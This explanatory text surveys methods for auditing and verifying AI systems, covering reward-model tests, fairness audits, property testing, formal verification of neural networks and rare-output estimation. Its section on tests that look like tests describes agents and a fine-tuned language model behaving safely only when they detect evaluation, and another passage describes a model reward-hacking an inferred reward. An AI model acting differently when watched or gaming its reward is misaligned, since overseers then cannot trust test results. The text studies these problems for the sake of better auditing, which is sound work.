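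If routes can cross any number of beds, no finite list of questions can rule this out, because the kink could lie just beyond the largest number of beds in any question. A tester who knew the kink was at three beds could add the number of beds beyond three as a feature, and the method would work again. A tester who knew only that the cost came from a small ReLU network could try to recover the network from its kinks, but that would take many more queries.

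Brown and colleagues point out that features can be arbitrarily complicated and can come from a neural network. In a reward model built from LLaMA 7B, they could be the 4,096 numbers that feed the last layer. The certificate would then hold only if people's true reward were a weighted sum of those numbers. If the numbers left out something people care about, no choice of weights could account for it.

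### Driver's tests in simulation

In one small grid world, the person's reward was 50 for a green goal square, −1 for a white square and −50 for a blue one. Two comparisons were enough to certify any robot whose reward used these features. The robot had to prefer reaching the goal to visiting more white squares, and white squares to blue ones. On random grids with varying numbers of features, tests based on comparisons made no mistakes, as the theory predicts.

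Watching a robot's actions gives weaker evidence if the tester knows nothing about how it chooses them. A robot that picks one of four actions at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of picking the only correct one ten times in a row. Ten correct actions therefore cannot prove that a robot is aligned, and Brown and colleagues show that no finite number can. In their experiments, tests that used the best method of choosing states were still nearly always right about whether the robot was aligned.

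They also built tests for a driving simulator, in which the person answered comparisons instead of writing down a reward. With a simulated person, the best tests distinguished aligned from misaligned rewards with 100% accuracy, and one of them used only six questions, selected from 100 comparisons. In a pilot study with real people's answers, accuracy was 72%. Real people answer less consistently than a simulated person, and their preferences may not be a weighted sum of the simulator's features.

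Another theorem doesn't need the weighted sum, but the tester must be able to build environments and see the robot's entire policy in them. In each state, the robot can either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise. Suppose the person's reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.6 in some state. The robot should stay there if α is 0.55 and gamble if α is 0.65. If it does both, its own rescaled reward for that state is between 0.55 and 0.65.

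Testing the robot in two environments, one with the lower odds in every state and one with the higher odds, bounds its reward everywhere and so rules out an undetected spike. With a discount factor of 0.9 and errors of at most 0.05, the robot loses at most 1 point out of a possible 10 in any environment with the same states. Brown and colleagues count the two environments as two queries, but each query requires an action for every state, so a world with a million states requires about two million answers.

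### What the answers leave open

An auditor can determine the one quantity they care about without identifying the whole function. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies this for yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals. The auditor wants to know the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' approval rates. The auditor can ask for the decision on any application and knows what class of functions the lender's model belongs to, such as linear classifiers.

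The version space is the set of functions in the class that match every answer so far. An audit is manipulation-proof with tolerance ε if every function in the version space has a gap within ε of the auditor's estimate. If the lender later switches to another model in the class that gives the same answers, the estimate will still be correct to within ε.

If the class is simple, a few well-chosen questions can be enough. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose credit score reaches some threshold, and there are 1,024 possible thresholds. The auditor can find the threshold with ten questions by halving the range each time. The threshold determines every decision and therefore the gap.

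A richer class of models gives the lender more freedom to change its decisions after the audit. Suppose the model could make any combination of decisions about the 800 applicants in one group. A random sample of 400 estimates their approval rate to within about five percentage points, but this estimate is reliable only if the lender keeps the same model. If the lender approved half of the sample, it could later switch to a model that makes the same decisions on the sample but approves all of the other 400 applicants, or none of them. The group's approval rate could then be anything from 25% to 75%.

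Yan and Zhang find the best sequence of questions by treating the audit as a game against an opponent who gives the least helpful answers. The auditor always picks the question that minimizes the number of further questions needed in the worst case. The game ends when all the functions consistent with the answers have gaps within 2ε of one another, because the midpoint of the range of gaps is then within ε of the true gap. No deterministic method has a better worst case. Finding the best question is computationally intractable, so they also provide a more practical randomized method that needs somewhat more questions.

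### When choosing the questions doesn't help

In Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, the lender's model can be any function on a finite set of people. One decision then gives no information about any other. If the auditor checks a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other, the possible gaps cover a range of width

2 − (p₁ + p₂).

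Before any audit, the gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of width 2. Checking 10% of each group reduces the width only to 1.8. The width depends on how many people the auditor checks in each group but not on which ones, so no way of choosing them can narrow the range more than picking the same number from each group at random.

A model with limited memory is easier to audit. Suppose a lender's model stores decisions for m people and refuses everyone else, and the two groups have 300 and 700 members. With m = 10, the possible gaps between the groups' approval rates cover a range of only 10/300 + 10/700, or about 0.05, before the auditor asks anything. With m = 800 and an audit of 100 people, the memory limit no longer restricts the model, and the formula for unrestricted functions applies.

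Godinot and colleagues found a similar pattern in models used in practice. They compared linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and combinations of trees on three datasets, with 500 settings in total. Each audit covered a random 10% of the data. The more easily a class of models could fit random labels, the wider the range of gaps that were still possible after the audit. For the most flexible classes, this range came close to the maximum of 2 on two datasets. For linear models, it stayed very small on the two larger datasets, but even these models were hard to audit on the third, which had only 395 students.

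Lower bounds from August 2026 show how much damage a lender can do after an audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, count the decisions that would widen the gap if the lender reversed them. These are the refusals in the favoured group and the approvals in the other group. If there are N such decisions, the auditor checks B people and the larger group has s members, a lender with an unrestricted model can always widen the gap by at least

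(N − B)/s, or by 0 if B is greater than N.

Suppose each group has 500 people, and the lender approves 300 in one group and 250 in the other. The gap is 0.1, and N is 200 + 250 = 450. After an audit of 100 people, the lender can widen the gap by 350/500 = 0.7, to 0.8. The auditor would have to check 450 people, almost half of the total, to prevent any increase.

To hold the increase to 0.7, the auditor must check exactly the decisions the lender would want to reverse, which requires knowing them in advance. Such a sample would also give a very poor estimate of the gap, because it would contain only refusals from one group and only approvals from the other. If the sample has to include equal numbers from both groups and estimate the gap to within 0.05, the smallest possible increase is 0.785.

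Verma and colleagues also tested logistic regression and neural networks, which cannot fit every combination of decisions. The increases stayed below the theoretical bounds. Checking the people nearest to the model's decision boundary left less room for manipulation than random checks did, especially for neural networks. This does not contradict Godinot and colleagues' theorem, which covers only unrestricted functions. The method uses the model's confidence or each person's distance from the boundary, which an auditor who sees only decisions would not have.

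### Having a property or being far from it

The demographic parity gap is an average over many people, so a few odd decisions hardly affect it. Property testing, a field of theoretical computer science, deals with claims about every input, such as the claim that a function is constant, but it tests only whether such claims hold approximately. A function is ε-far from a property if it differs from every function with that property on more than a share ε of inputs (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024, *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*). A tester with one-sided error always accepts functions that have the property and rejects functions that are ε-far from it with a probability of at least 2/3. It may accept or reject functions in between.

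To test whether a function is constant, a tester can pick two random inputs and reject the function if the outputs differ. If the function is ε-far from constant, no single output covers more than 1 − ε of the inputs, so each pair gives different outputs with probability at least ε. For ε = 0.01, 110 pairs are enough to reject the function with probability 2/3. The number of pairs needed does not depend on how many coordinates the inputs have.

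Earlier calculations, in which the number of tests grew exponentially with the number of dimensions, were about narrow spikes. A function with a narrow spike is close to a flat function. If a function is 0 everywhere except on a millionth of its inputs, changing its values on that millionth makes it constant, so a tester with ε = 0.01 will almost certainly accept it. Lowering ε to a millionth raises the number of pairs to about 1.1 million.

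Testers also exist for linearity, the assumption behind the garden test. A classic one picks two inputs x and y and checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). The robot that ignores every bed after the third would fail this check on two routes that each cross two beds, because the two penalties add up to 12, but the penalty for four beds is only 9. A robot whose penalties were linear for all but a tiny share of routes would probably pass. Overman and colleagues note that most results in the field concern finite sets of inputs and that continuous inputs are generally difficult.

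They use property testers to adjust a model as well as to judge it. For example, a model of cancer survival should predict shorter survival at later stages, but a trained model may break this rule for some patients. Their method replaces each prediction f(x) with an interval from f(x) − λ₁ to f(x) + λ₂. The intervals accommodate the property if some function with that property lies within all of them.

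The method widens the intervals until a basic property test rejects rarely enough on calibration data. For a target rejection rate of α = 1% and 999 calibration tests, it allows up to nine rejections. If the basic test rejects ε-far intervals with probability at least ρ, the finished intervals are ε-far with probability at most α/ρ, which is 5% when ρ = 20%.

The width of the intervals shows roughly how much the predictions would have to change for the property to hold on most inputs. This conformal method works with any model, but its guarantee covers inputs like those in the calibration data, and a rare violation may not affect the intervals.

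### When tests look like tests

The inputs in a calibration set or an audit sample can differ recognizably from those a model receives in real use. A language model may respond to the cues that distinguish test inputs from real ones, such as the format of a prompt. If it does, auditors who add more tests with the same cues would learn little about how the model behaves without them.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a non-identifiability result for this situation, meaning that the observed behaviour cannot show which of several possible policies produced it. The theorem has three assumptions:

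- The evaluator observes the agent in only a finite set of interactions.
- The agent's policy may depend on a signal that is correlated with the evaluation.
- The possible policies include two that behave identically in the observed interactions but differently elsewhere.

In the proof, both policies give every possible test record the same probability, so no method of analysing the record can tell them apart. The proof relies mainly on the third assumption, and Santos-Grueiro presents the result as a conditional limit on what tests can establish. If the auditor has good reason to reject that assumption, as when the robot's costs must be a weighted sum of minutes and beds, a finite test can still be enough.

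The hidden behaviour can be common. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but half of the layouts in real use do not. Suppose the agent takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. It passes every test, then takes the shortcut about half the time in real use. Testing it on ten random layouts from real use would reveal the shortcut with 99.9% probability.

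Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same purpose implicitly. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such a policy, but not how often training would do so by accident.

The strength of the cue limits how much the agent's behaviour can change between tests and real use. Suppose that the two are equally common and that the cue gives I nats of information about which one the agent is in. The probability of any action can then differ between them by at most √(2I). If the cue lets the agent guess correctly 60% of the time, the difference is at most about 20 percentage points. If it guesses correctly 51% of the time, the difference is at most 2 points.

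A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Its suspicion also doesn't determine I by itself. If a model suspected a test in 90% of its evaluations and equally often in real use, its suspicion would carry no information about which situation it was in.

Auditors can weaken the cue by drawing their tests from real use. They can also look for evidence beyond the agent's answers, such as the reasoning text it writes while planning, but this evidence may become harder to use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had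 expected. Realistic tests also have a theoretical limit, because under standard cryptographic assumptions some hidden behaviours escape every efficient test.

### Reporting what remains undetermined

When the evidence fits many different rewards, an audit can still report how much they vary. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) do this with Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and updates it as evidence arrives. They trained six language models of up to about a billion parameters to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then compared replies from before and after training to infer the reward.

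The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. It fits the weights with the Bradley–Terry formula, treating the trained model's reply as the preferred one in each pair, and produces an average and a spread for each weight. A wide spread means that the replies leave the weight largely undetermined.

Such an audit could show the effect of missing evidence. Suppose an auditor uses one weight for toxicity in tests and another for toxicity in real use. Both weights start at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and all the evidence comes from tests. The test weight might end up at −2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the real-use weight would stay at 0 with a standard deviation of 1 because no observation depends on it. An auditor who used a single weight for both would also report −2 and 0.1 for real use, without any evidence from real use.

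Bou and colleagues divided the comparisons into five rounds. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the distribution narrowed after every round, and the inferred reward became better at identifying the trained model's replies. The narrowing alone is weak evidence, because in this statistical model more comparisons narrow the distribution even if the true reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features.

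Training a new model on the inferred reward was a stronger check. A model trained on the first round's reward hacked it by writing repetitive, off-topic replies that ended abruptly. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did.

The inferred rewards were also more uncertain for texts farther from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989 between a reward's variance and the text's distance. Much of this follows from using a weighted sum, since an error in a weight has a larger effect when the feature has an extreme value.

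The reported uncertainty covers only the kinds of reward the auditor allowed for. In the garden, a Bayesian auditor who assumes a weighted sum would become confident about the penalty for crossing 20 beds after enough answers about routes with up to three, because a weighted sum cannot have a kink between three and 20. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums are too restrictive for complex behaviour and suggest more flexible functions. An auditor who allowed for kinks would report more uncertainty about the 20-bed route and would have to ask about longer routes to reduce it.

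## Proving properties of a whole network

An auditor who can only ask questions has to ask about longer and longer routes to find out whether a robot's costs have a kink. A developer who has the network's weights can instead calculate bounds on the network's output for every route at once. This is called formal verification. It can prove that a property holds throughout a domain, find an input that violates the property, or do neither if the bounds are too loose.

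### Properties of one run and of two

In symbols, the first section's definition of local robustness at an input x₀ is

class(x) = class(x₀) for every x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε.

The only unknown is x. Global robustness replaces the fixed input with a second unknown:

class(x) = class(y) for every x and y in the domain with |x − y| ≤ ε.

A single bad input refutes local robustness at x₀, but refuting global robustness takes a pair of inputs, neither of which needs to look wrong by itself. Researchers call global robustness a 2-safety property because every violation involves two runs of the network.

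No classifier with a boundary meets the second definition, so Athavale and colleagues apply it only where the network is confident. For numerical outputs, such as rewards or steering angles, there is another way round the problem. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use a definition that limits how far the output can move:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ δ for every x and y in the domain with |x − y| ≤ ε.

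With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the ramp in the first section passes and the spike fails, because the spike's reward changes by 1 between x = 3 and x = 3.1. A proof of the global property also limits how much the reward can change over longer distances. Ten steps of 0.1 cover a distance of 1, so the reward can change by at most 1 over that distance.

The simplest way to check pairs of inputs is self-composition. The developer combines two copies of the network into one network with twice as many inputs and units, then runs an ordinary verifier on it. The verifier has to derive from scratch that the two copies behave alike on similar inputs.

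### Bounds for a network with two units

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, explain the basic techniques with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLU units and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Suppose a developer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 2.2. The crudest method bounds each unit separately. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so the total is at most 3. This bound is too high because the first unit reaches its maximum only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, 0).

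A better method keeps track of how the units depend on the inputs. It writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1:

x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂.

The points that such expressions can reach form a zonotope, a shape whose opposite sides are parallel. Weighted sums turn zonotopes into zonotopes without loss of precision. The first unit receives 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, which is never negative, so it passes the value on unchanged.

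The second unit receives z = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂, which runs from −1 to 1. Its output has a kink at z = 0, and no single linear expression can describe it. Over this range, however, max(0, z) always lies between the parallel lines z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. The verifier therefore uses the line halfway between them and adds a new unknown, e₃, to cover the error:

0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃.

Adding the two units gives 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, which lies between 0 and 2.5. Athavale and colleagues allow a wider error in their version of the example and get a range of 0 to 3. In a deeper network, every unit that might be on or off adds another unknown, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

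The bound of 2.5 neither proves nor refutes the property. The expression reaches 2.5 when all three unknowns are 1, which corresponds to the input (1, 1). The network outputs only 2 on that input, so this is a false alarm.

The verifier can remove the error by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit is on and the output is 2x₁. Otherwise the unit is off and the output is x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can exceed 2, which proves the property for every input.

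Repeating this is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates bounds and tests any suspected violation on the real network. If the violation is a false alarm, the verifier splits the problem on another unit and repeats the process on each half. Once it has split on every unit, the network is linear in each case and the bounds are exact, but n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Verifiers therefore try to split first on the units that loosen the bound most, which they estimate from a formula with a separate term for each unit.

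### Global verifiers in 2024

Athavale and colleagues built their 2024 verifier by combining self-composition with Marabou, an existing tool for checking single runs. Marabou could not handle softmax, the final step that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, so they also bounded that step above and below with straight lines. The verifier can also find the lowest confidence above which a network is globally robust, by repeating the check at different thresholds. It worked for networks with up to 15 ReLU units, while local verifiers at the time could already handle thousands.

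Another 2024 tool, VHAGaR, looks for a similar threshold. In Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, confidence means the lead of the winning class's score over the next. The tool searches for the smallest lead that a given change to an image can never overturn. It gives each undecided ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For the second unit in the example above, the constraints are:

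output ≥ 0, output ≥ z, output ≤ a, and output ≤ z + 1 − a.

Setting a = 0 forces the output to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces it to be z. Commercial and academic software can optimize over constraints of this form, a problem known as a mixed-integer program.

Each overturned decision the software finds gives a lower bound on the threshold, and each proof gives an upper bound. With a three-hour limit, the average gap between the bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. VHAGaR was also about 130 times faster.

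These experiments also measured how much sampling misses. Checking images from a dataset gave lower bounds that were on average about nine times smaller than VHAGaR's, and checking random inputs gave bounds about 26 times smaller. The network could therefore be far more confident about a fragile decision than any of the samples suggested. In one test of whether a small black square in the middle of an image could turn a "2" into a "3", VHAGaR found the exact threshold, three times as high as the sampling methods' estimates.

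Part of this difference may not matter in practice. VHAGaR covers every possible combination of pixel values, including noise, so its worst case could be an image that no camera would produce.

### Following the difference between two runs

Verifiers published in 2026 handle larger networks by directly bounding the difference between two runs. In the two-unit network, for example, if two inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, the outputs differ by at most 0.2. A verifier that bounds each run separately can establish only that both outputs lie between 0 and 2, and therefore that they differ by at most 2.

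The first unit's output changes by exactly a + b. The second unit's input changes by c = a − b, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. A ReLU never reverses or magnifies a change, so the second unit's output changes by something between 0 and c. Over this range, that is at most c/2 + 0.1. The total change is therefore at most

a + b + (a − b)/2 + 0.1 = 1.5a + 0.5b + 0.1 ≤ 0.3.

This is much closer to the true limit of 0.2, and the verifier hasn't yet split the problem at all.

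TwoSafe, the tool that Athavale and colleagues presented in 2026, carries three zonotopes through the network, one for each run and one for the difference. The main difficulty was describing the pair of inputs. If both runs share all their unknowns, the inputs are always equal and the proof covers nothing. If they share none, the tool loses track of the fact that the inputs are close. Their solution, for a coordinate between 0 and 1 and a distance of 0.1, is

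x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂ and y = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃.

The shared unknown e₁ moves both inputs across the domain together, while e₂ slightly moves one input and e₃ the other. The researchers gave a computer-checked proof that these expressions cover exactly the pairs of inputs at most 0.1 apart. They call this construction a differential halo zonotope.

TwoSafe verified networks with up to 500 ReLU units in a wide layer, or six layers of 50, and with up to 561 inputs. Two of the four case studies used networks in real use, one that classifies particles at the CERN physics laboratory and one that recognizes human activities from wearable sensors.

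Athavale and colleagues also weakened the property. Under their 2024 definition, no nearby input may change a confident decision. The new definition allows the change unless the network is also confident in the second answer. Suppose a network classifies an image as a dog with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels makes it classify the image as a cat with 60% confidence. With a threshold of 80%, this violates the old definition but not the new one. The weaker property is reasonable if a person reviews every decision below the threshold, but it gives less protection if an agent acts on all its decisions.

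Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, adds branch and bound. Earlier methods split on whether a unit is on or off in one of the runs, so one unit can produce four cases across two runs. SABRE splits on whether the unit's input is higher in the first run or the second. In the example, if c is positive, the second unit adds at most c and the total change is at most 2a. If c is negative, the unit adds nothing and the total is at most a + b. Both bounds are at most 0.2, so two cases give the exact answer.

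In larger networks, splitting may not make the bounds exact. Even when the sign of c is known, the unit's output could change by anything from 0 to c, so some looseness remains however often SABRE splits. Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their method incomplete. In tests on 817 problems, including aircraft collision avoidance and traffic-sign recognition, it solved more problems, and solved them faster, than methods that split on individual units.

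Cohan and colleagues counted the linear regions of robot policies with at most 192 units, which is within the range TwoSafe has handled. Reward models built from language models are far larger and not piecewise linear, so neither tool applies to them as it stands.

### What the hardness results rule out

Verifiers use approximations because exact answers can take far too long. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) studies the worst-case running time of several such problems. Computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, and so is deciding whether the output is positive anywhere or approximating its maximum within any fixed factor. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can therefore reliably find the height of a reward model's tallest spike, even roughly, in time polynomial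 in the network's size.

NP-hardness describes the worst case over all networks, but verifiers often succeed on networks used in practice.

The straightforward exact method lists every linear region and checks each one. A single hidden layer of 100 units can divide a two-dimensional input space into up to about 5,000 regions, which a computer can check easily. With ten inputs, the maximum is about 2 × 10¹³. The time for n units and d inputs grows roughly as n^d.

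To find out whether a cleverer method could do much better, Froese and colleagues relate the problem to finding cliques, which are groups of points in a graph that are all linked to one another. They show how to convert a graph into a small network whose output is positive somewhere exactly when the graph contains a clique of k points. The number of inputs grows only in proportion to k, so a fast method for networks with few inputs would also be a fast method for finding small cliques.

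The table shows what this implies for a network with one hidden layer. The times are illustrative, assume n = 100 and d = 9, and leave out constant factors.

| Growth of the running time | Steps | Assumption that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| (nd)² | 810,000 | P ≠ NP |
| 2^d · n | 51,200 | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| n^√d | 1 million | Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| n^d | 10¹⁸ | none, since listing the regions achieves it |

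FPT ≠ W[1] is the assumption that no algorithm finds cliques of size k in time g(k) · n^c, where g can be any function and c does not depend on k. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for m variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cm) steps for some positive constant c. If this hypothesis is true, no algorithm can be much faster than n^d, and Froese and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that listing the regions is essentially optimal.

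OpenAI refuted the hypothesis the following month with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation, also with a computer-checked proof. The claim that region listing is optimal has therefore lost its support, though it may still be true. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow makes this point about all the results that relied on the hypothesis. The first two rows of the table still stand because they do not depend on it.

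Theorists have begun to look for replacements. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) examines which of the old bounds follow from the assumption in the second row. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (MIT Hardness Group and Brunner, 2026) starts from the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is roughly that no algorithm solves satisfiability problems in 2^(n^r) steps for any r below 1. The new algorithms are far too slow to contradict it.

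The refutation has not made verification any faster either. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general, because converting them to 3-SAT can add too many variables. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility whenever there are fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger problem.

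### Undecidable for programs, decidable for a fixed network

Some papers go further and conclude that no algorithm can verify alignment, however long it runs. They rely on Rice's theorem (1953). If some programs have a particular property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

No algorithm can judge the safety of every program. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q and then does something unsafe if Q finishes. The new program is safe exactly when Q runs forever. An algorithm that could judge the safety of every program could therefore also tell whether any program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

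A fixed ReLU network on a bounded domain cannot encode such a question, because it always stops after the same number of steps. It also has finitely many linear regions, and a computer can find the highest and lowest output in each. A network with 300 units has at most 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Checking them all would take far too long in practice, but it would eventually give the right answer. The same is true of a language model with a finite vocabulary and a limit on input length.

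In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that safety is decidable for a single finite system, though intractable in the worst case. The paper argues that this isn't enough for a general AI that can rewrite itself. Its developer would need a guarantee that covers whatever the system might become, and no algorithm can determine for every such system whether its next modification will keep it safe.

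The argument applies only if the guarantee must be given in advance and cover every possible modification. A developer who freezes the weights and verifies each new version before using it faces a series of separate, decidable problems. The result applies more strongly to an agent that runs a network repeatedly, writes its own programs and has no fixed limit on memory, because questions about everything such an agent might eventually do are questions about arbitrary programs.

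Even then, Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, so people can still prove that a particular program is safe. For example, a developer could put a simple filter between an agent and the outside world and prove that only commands on an approved list get through, without proving anything about the agent.

### Networks built to be smooth

A developer can avoid much of the difficulty by limiting a network's steepness before training it. If training keeps every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 or below, the whole network's constant is also at most 1, so the developer doesn't have to compute it. The usual method is to divide each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input.

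With ordinary ReLUs, this can make a function flatter than the limit requires. The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as

max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Each of the two layers can stretch straight-line distances by a factor of √2. Dividing both sets of weights by √2 lowers each factor to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2, which is half as steep as allowed. Some designs therefore replace the ReLU with a unit that sorts two numbers. The first layer outputs x/√2 and −x/√2, the unit puts the larger one first, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. The result is exactly |x|, and no layer stretches distances by a factor of more than 1.

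Limiting a classifier's steepness does not necessarily reduce its accuracy. Dividing all its scores by 10 makes it ten times less steep and leaves every decision the same. However, it also makes every lead ten times smaller, so the radius within which a decision cannot change stays the same. Increasing that radius requires both large leads and a low limit on steepness, which is impossible where inputs with different correct answers lie close to each other.

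A small Lipschitz constant can prevent a reward model from fitting annotators' choices well. Suppose two replies lie 0.1 apart and annotators always prefer the first. With a constant of 1, the rewards can differ by at most 0.1, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the preferred reply a probability of at most 52.5%. Raising that to 95% would take a constant of about 30. But a limit of 30 would also allow the spike in the first section, whose steepest slope was 10.

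A classifier can also obtain its guarantee by leaving some inputs unanswered. Athavale and colleagues mention an earlier design with an additional "no answer" class, which the network outputs whenever its lead is too small for the known Lipschitz constant. The agent in the first section, which picks between a reply with reward r(x) and a standard one worth 0.5, could use the same rule. Suppose its choices must not change when x moves by up to 0.2. With a constant of 1, it would have to decline when its lead was below 0.2, which is the case for x between 0.3 and 0.7. With the spike, the constant is 10, so it would need a lead of 2. The largest lead anywhere is 1.5, so it would never answer.

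Restricting the shape of the function can make exact analysis easier too. In an input-convex network, the weights after the first layer cannot be negative, so every kink bends the function upwards. Froese and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant of such a network can be computed in polynomial time if distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes in the coordinates. The function also cannot spike upwards, because it would have to bend downwards at the top of the spike. But for the same reason, an input-convex reward model could not learn that extra detail stops being useful beyond some point.

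### Writing "aligned" as a checkable property

A verifier needs an exactly stated property to prove, and robustness is a poor substitute for alignment. A reward model that gives every reply the same score is perfectly robust but useless. If a reward model adds 0.01 per word up to a limit, adding or removing a word changes the score by at most 0.01, so a verifier would confirm that the model is smooth even though it rewards padding. A reward model that correctly distinguishes 17 from 18 in the answer to a sum would fail the same check.

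Gumbau Mezquita defines an alignment property as a set of functions that count as safe, and takes that set as given. Even a verifier with unlimited time would need someone to supply it. For example, checking that a reward model never scores a dangerous reply above a safe one requires a formula that separates the two kinds of reply. If developers had a reliable formula, they could have used it as the reward. They could separate the replies with a trained classifier instead, but that is another learned function and makes errors too. A reward model could then pass because the dangerous replies it favours are ones the classifier mistakes for safe.

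The domain is also hard to describe. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen observe that a formal description of the meaningful inputs generally doesn't exist, so VHAGaR also has to consider noise. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use a program that generates realistic inputs, but the resulting guarantee is only probabilistic.

Narrower properties are easier to write down. In the previous section's garden example, no finite list of questions could rule out a robot whose cost for flower beds stops rising after the third. If a small ReLU network computes the cost, the robot's owner could ask a verifier to prove that each extra bed adds at least 2.9 to the cost, for any route with up to 1,000 beds. Like global robustness, this property compares two runs of the network. For the faulty robot, the verifier would return two routes with the same length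 and the same cost, one crossing three beds and the other four.

Such a proof would cover every route in the domain, including those nobody thought to ask about, but only in terms of minutes and flower beds. If the owner also wanted the robot to avoid a nest in the hedge, and the network had no input for nests, the proof would still hold even if the robot drove through the nest.

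## Estimating and finding rare behaviour

The verifiers in the previous section can handle networks with a few hundred units, but a large language model has billions of parameters. For a network of that size, an auditor can instead estimate how often a behaviour occurs, or search for an example of it. Ordinary random testing does neither well when the behaviour is very rare.

### What a clean record shows

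If an auditor tests a million random inputs and sees no failures, the auditor can conclude only that the true failure rate is probably below about three in a million. This result can't be used to distinguish a rate of 10^−10 from a rate of 10^−20, because the chance of seeing no failures would be 99.99% at the first rate and even closer to 100% at the second.

The difference matters once many people use the system. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 10^−10 means one failure every ten days on average, while a rate of 10^−20 means one about every 270 million years.

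### Estimating the probability of a rare output

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls this problem low probability estimation. The auditor has a network, an exact description of the input distribution, and a yes-or-no property of the output, and must estimate the probability that the output has the property when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling.

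They tested four methods on language models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random token strings of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code. The rare event was the model giving a particular token the highest score for the next position. The researchers first measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. These probabilities lay between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They then limited each method to the equivalent of 65,536 runs, a number at which plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

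Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event common and then corrects for the change. For example, suppose inputs consist of five tokens, each chosen from 100 equally likely options, and a model fails only when all five are "red". The failure probability is 0.01^5, or 10^−10. If the auditor instead picks "red" half the time at each position, one input in 32 fails. These failures are 50^5 (about 312 million) times as common as under the original distribution, so the auditor counts each one as 1/50^5 of a failure. The resulting estimate averages 10^−10 over repeated samples, and a thousand inputs typically give an answer within about 18% of that.

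The auditor must find out which tokens to favour. One of Wu and Hilton's methods uses slopes to estimate how much each token raises the target's score on average. The other moves through complete inputs by swapping one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination. This search is much like the one Christian and colleagues ran on a reward model. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

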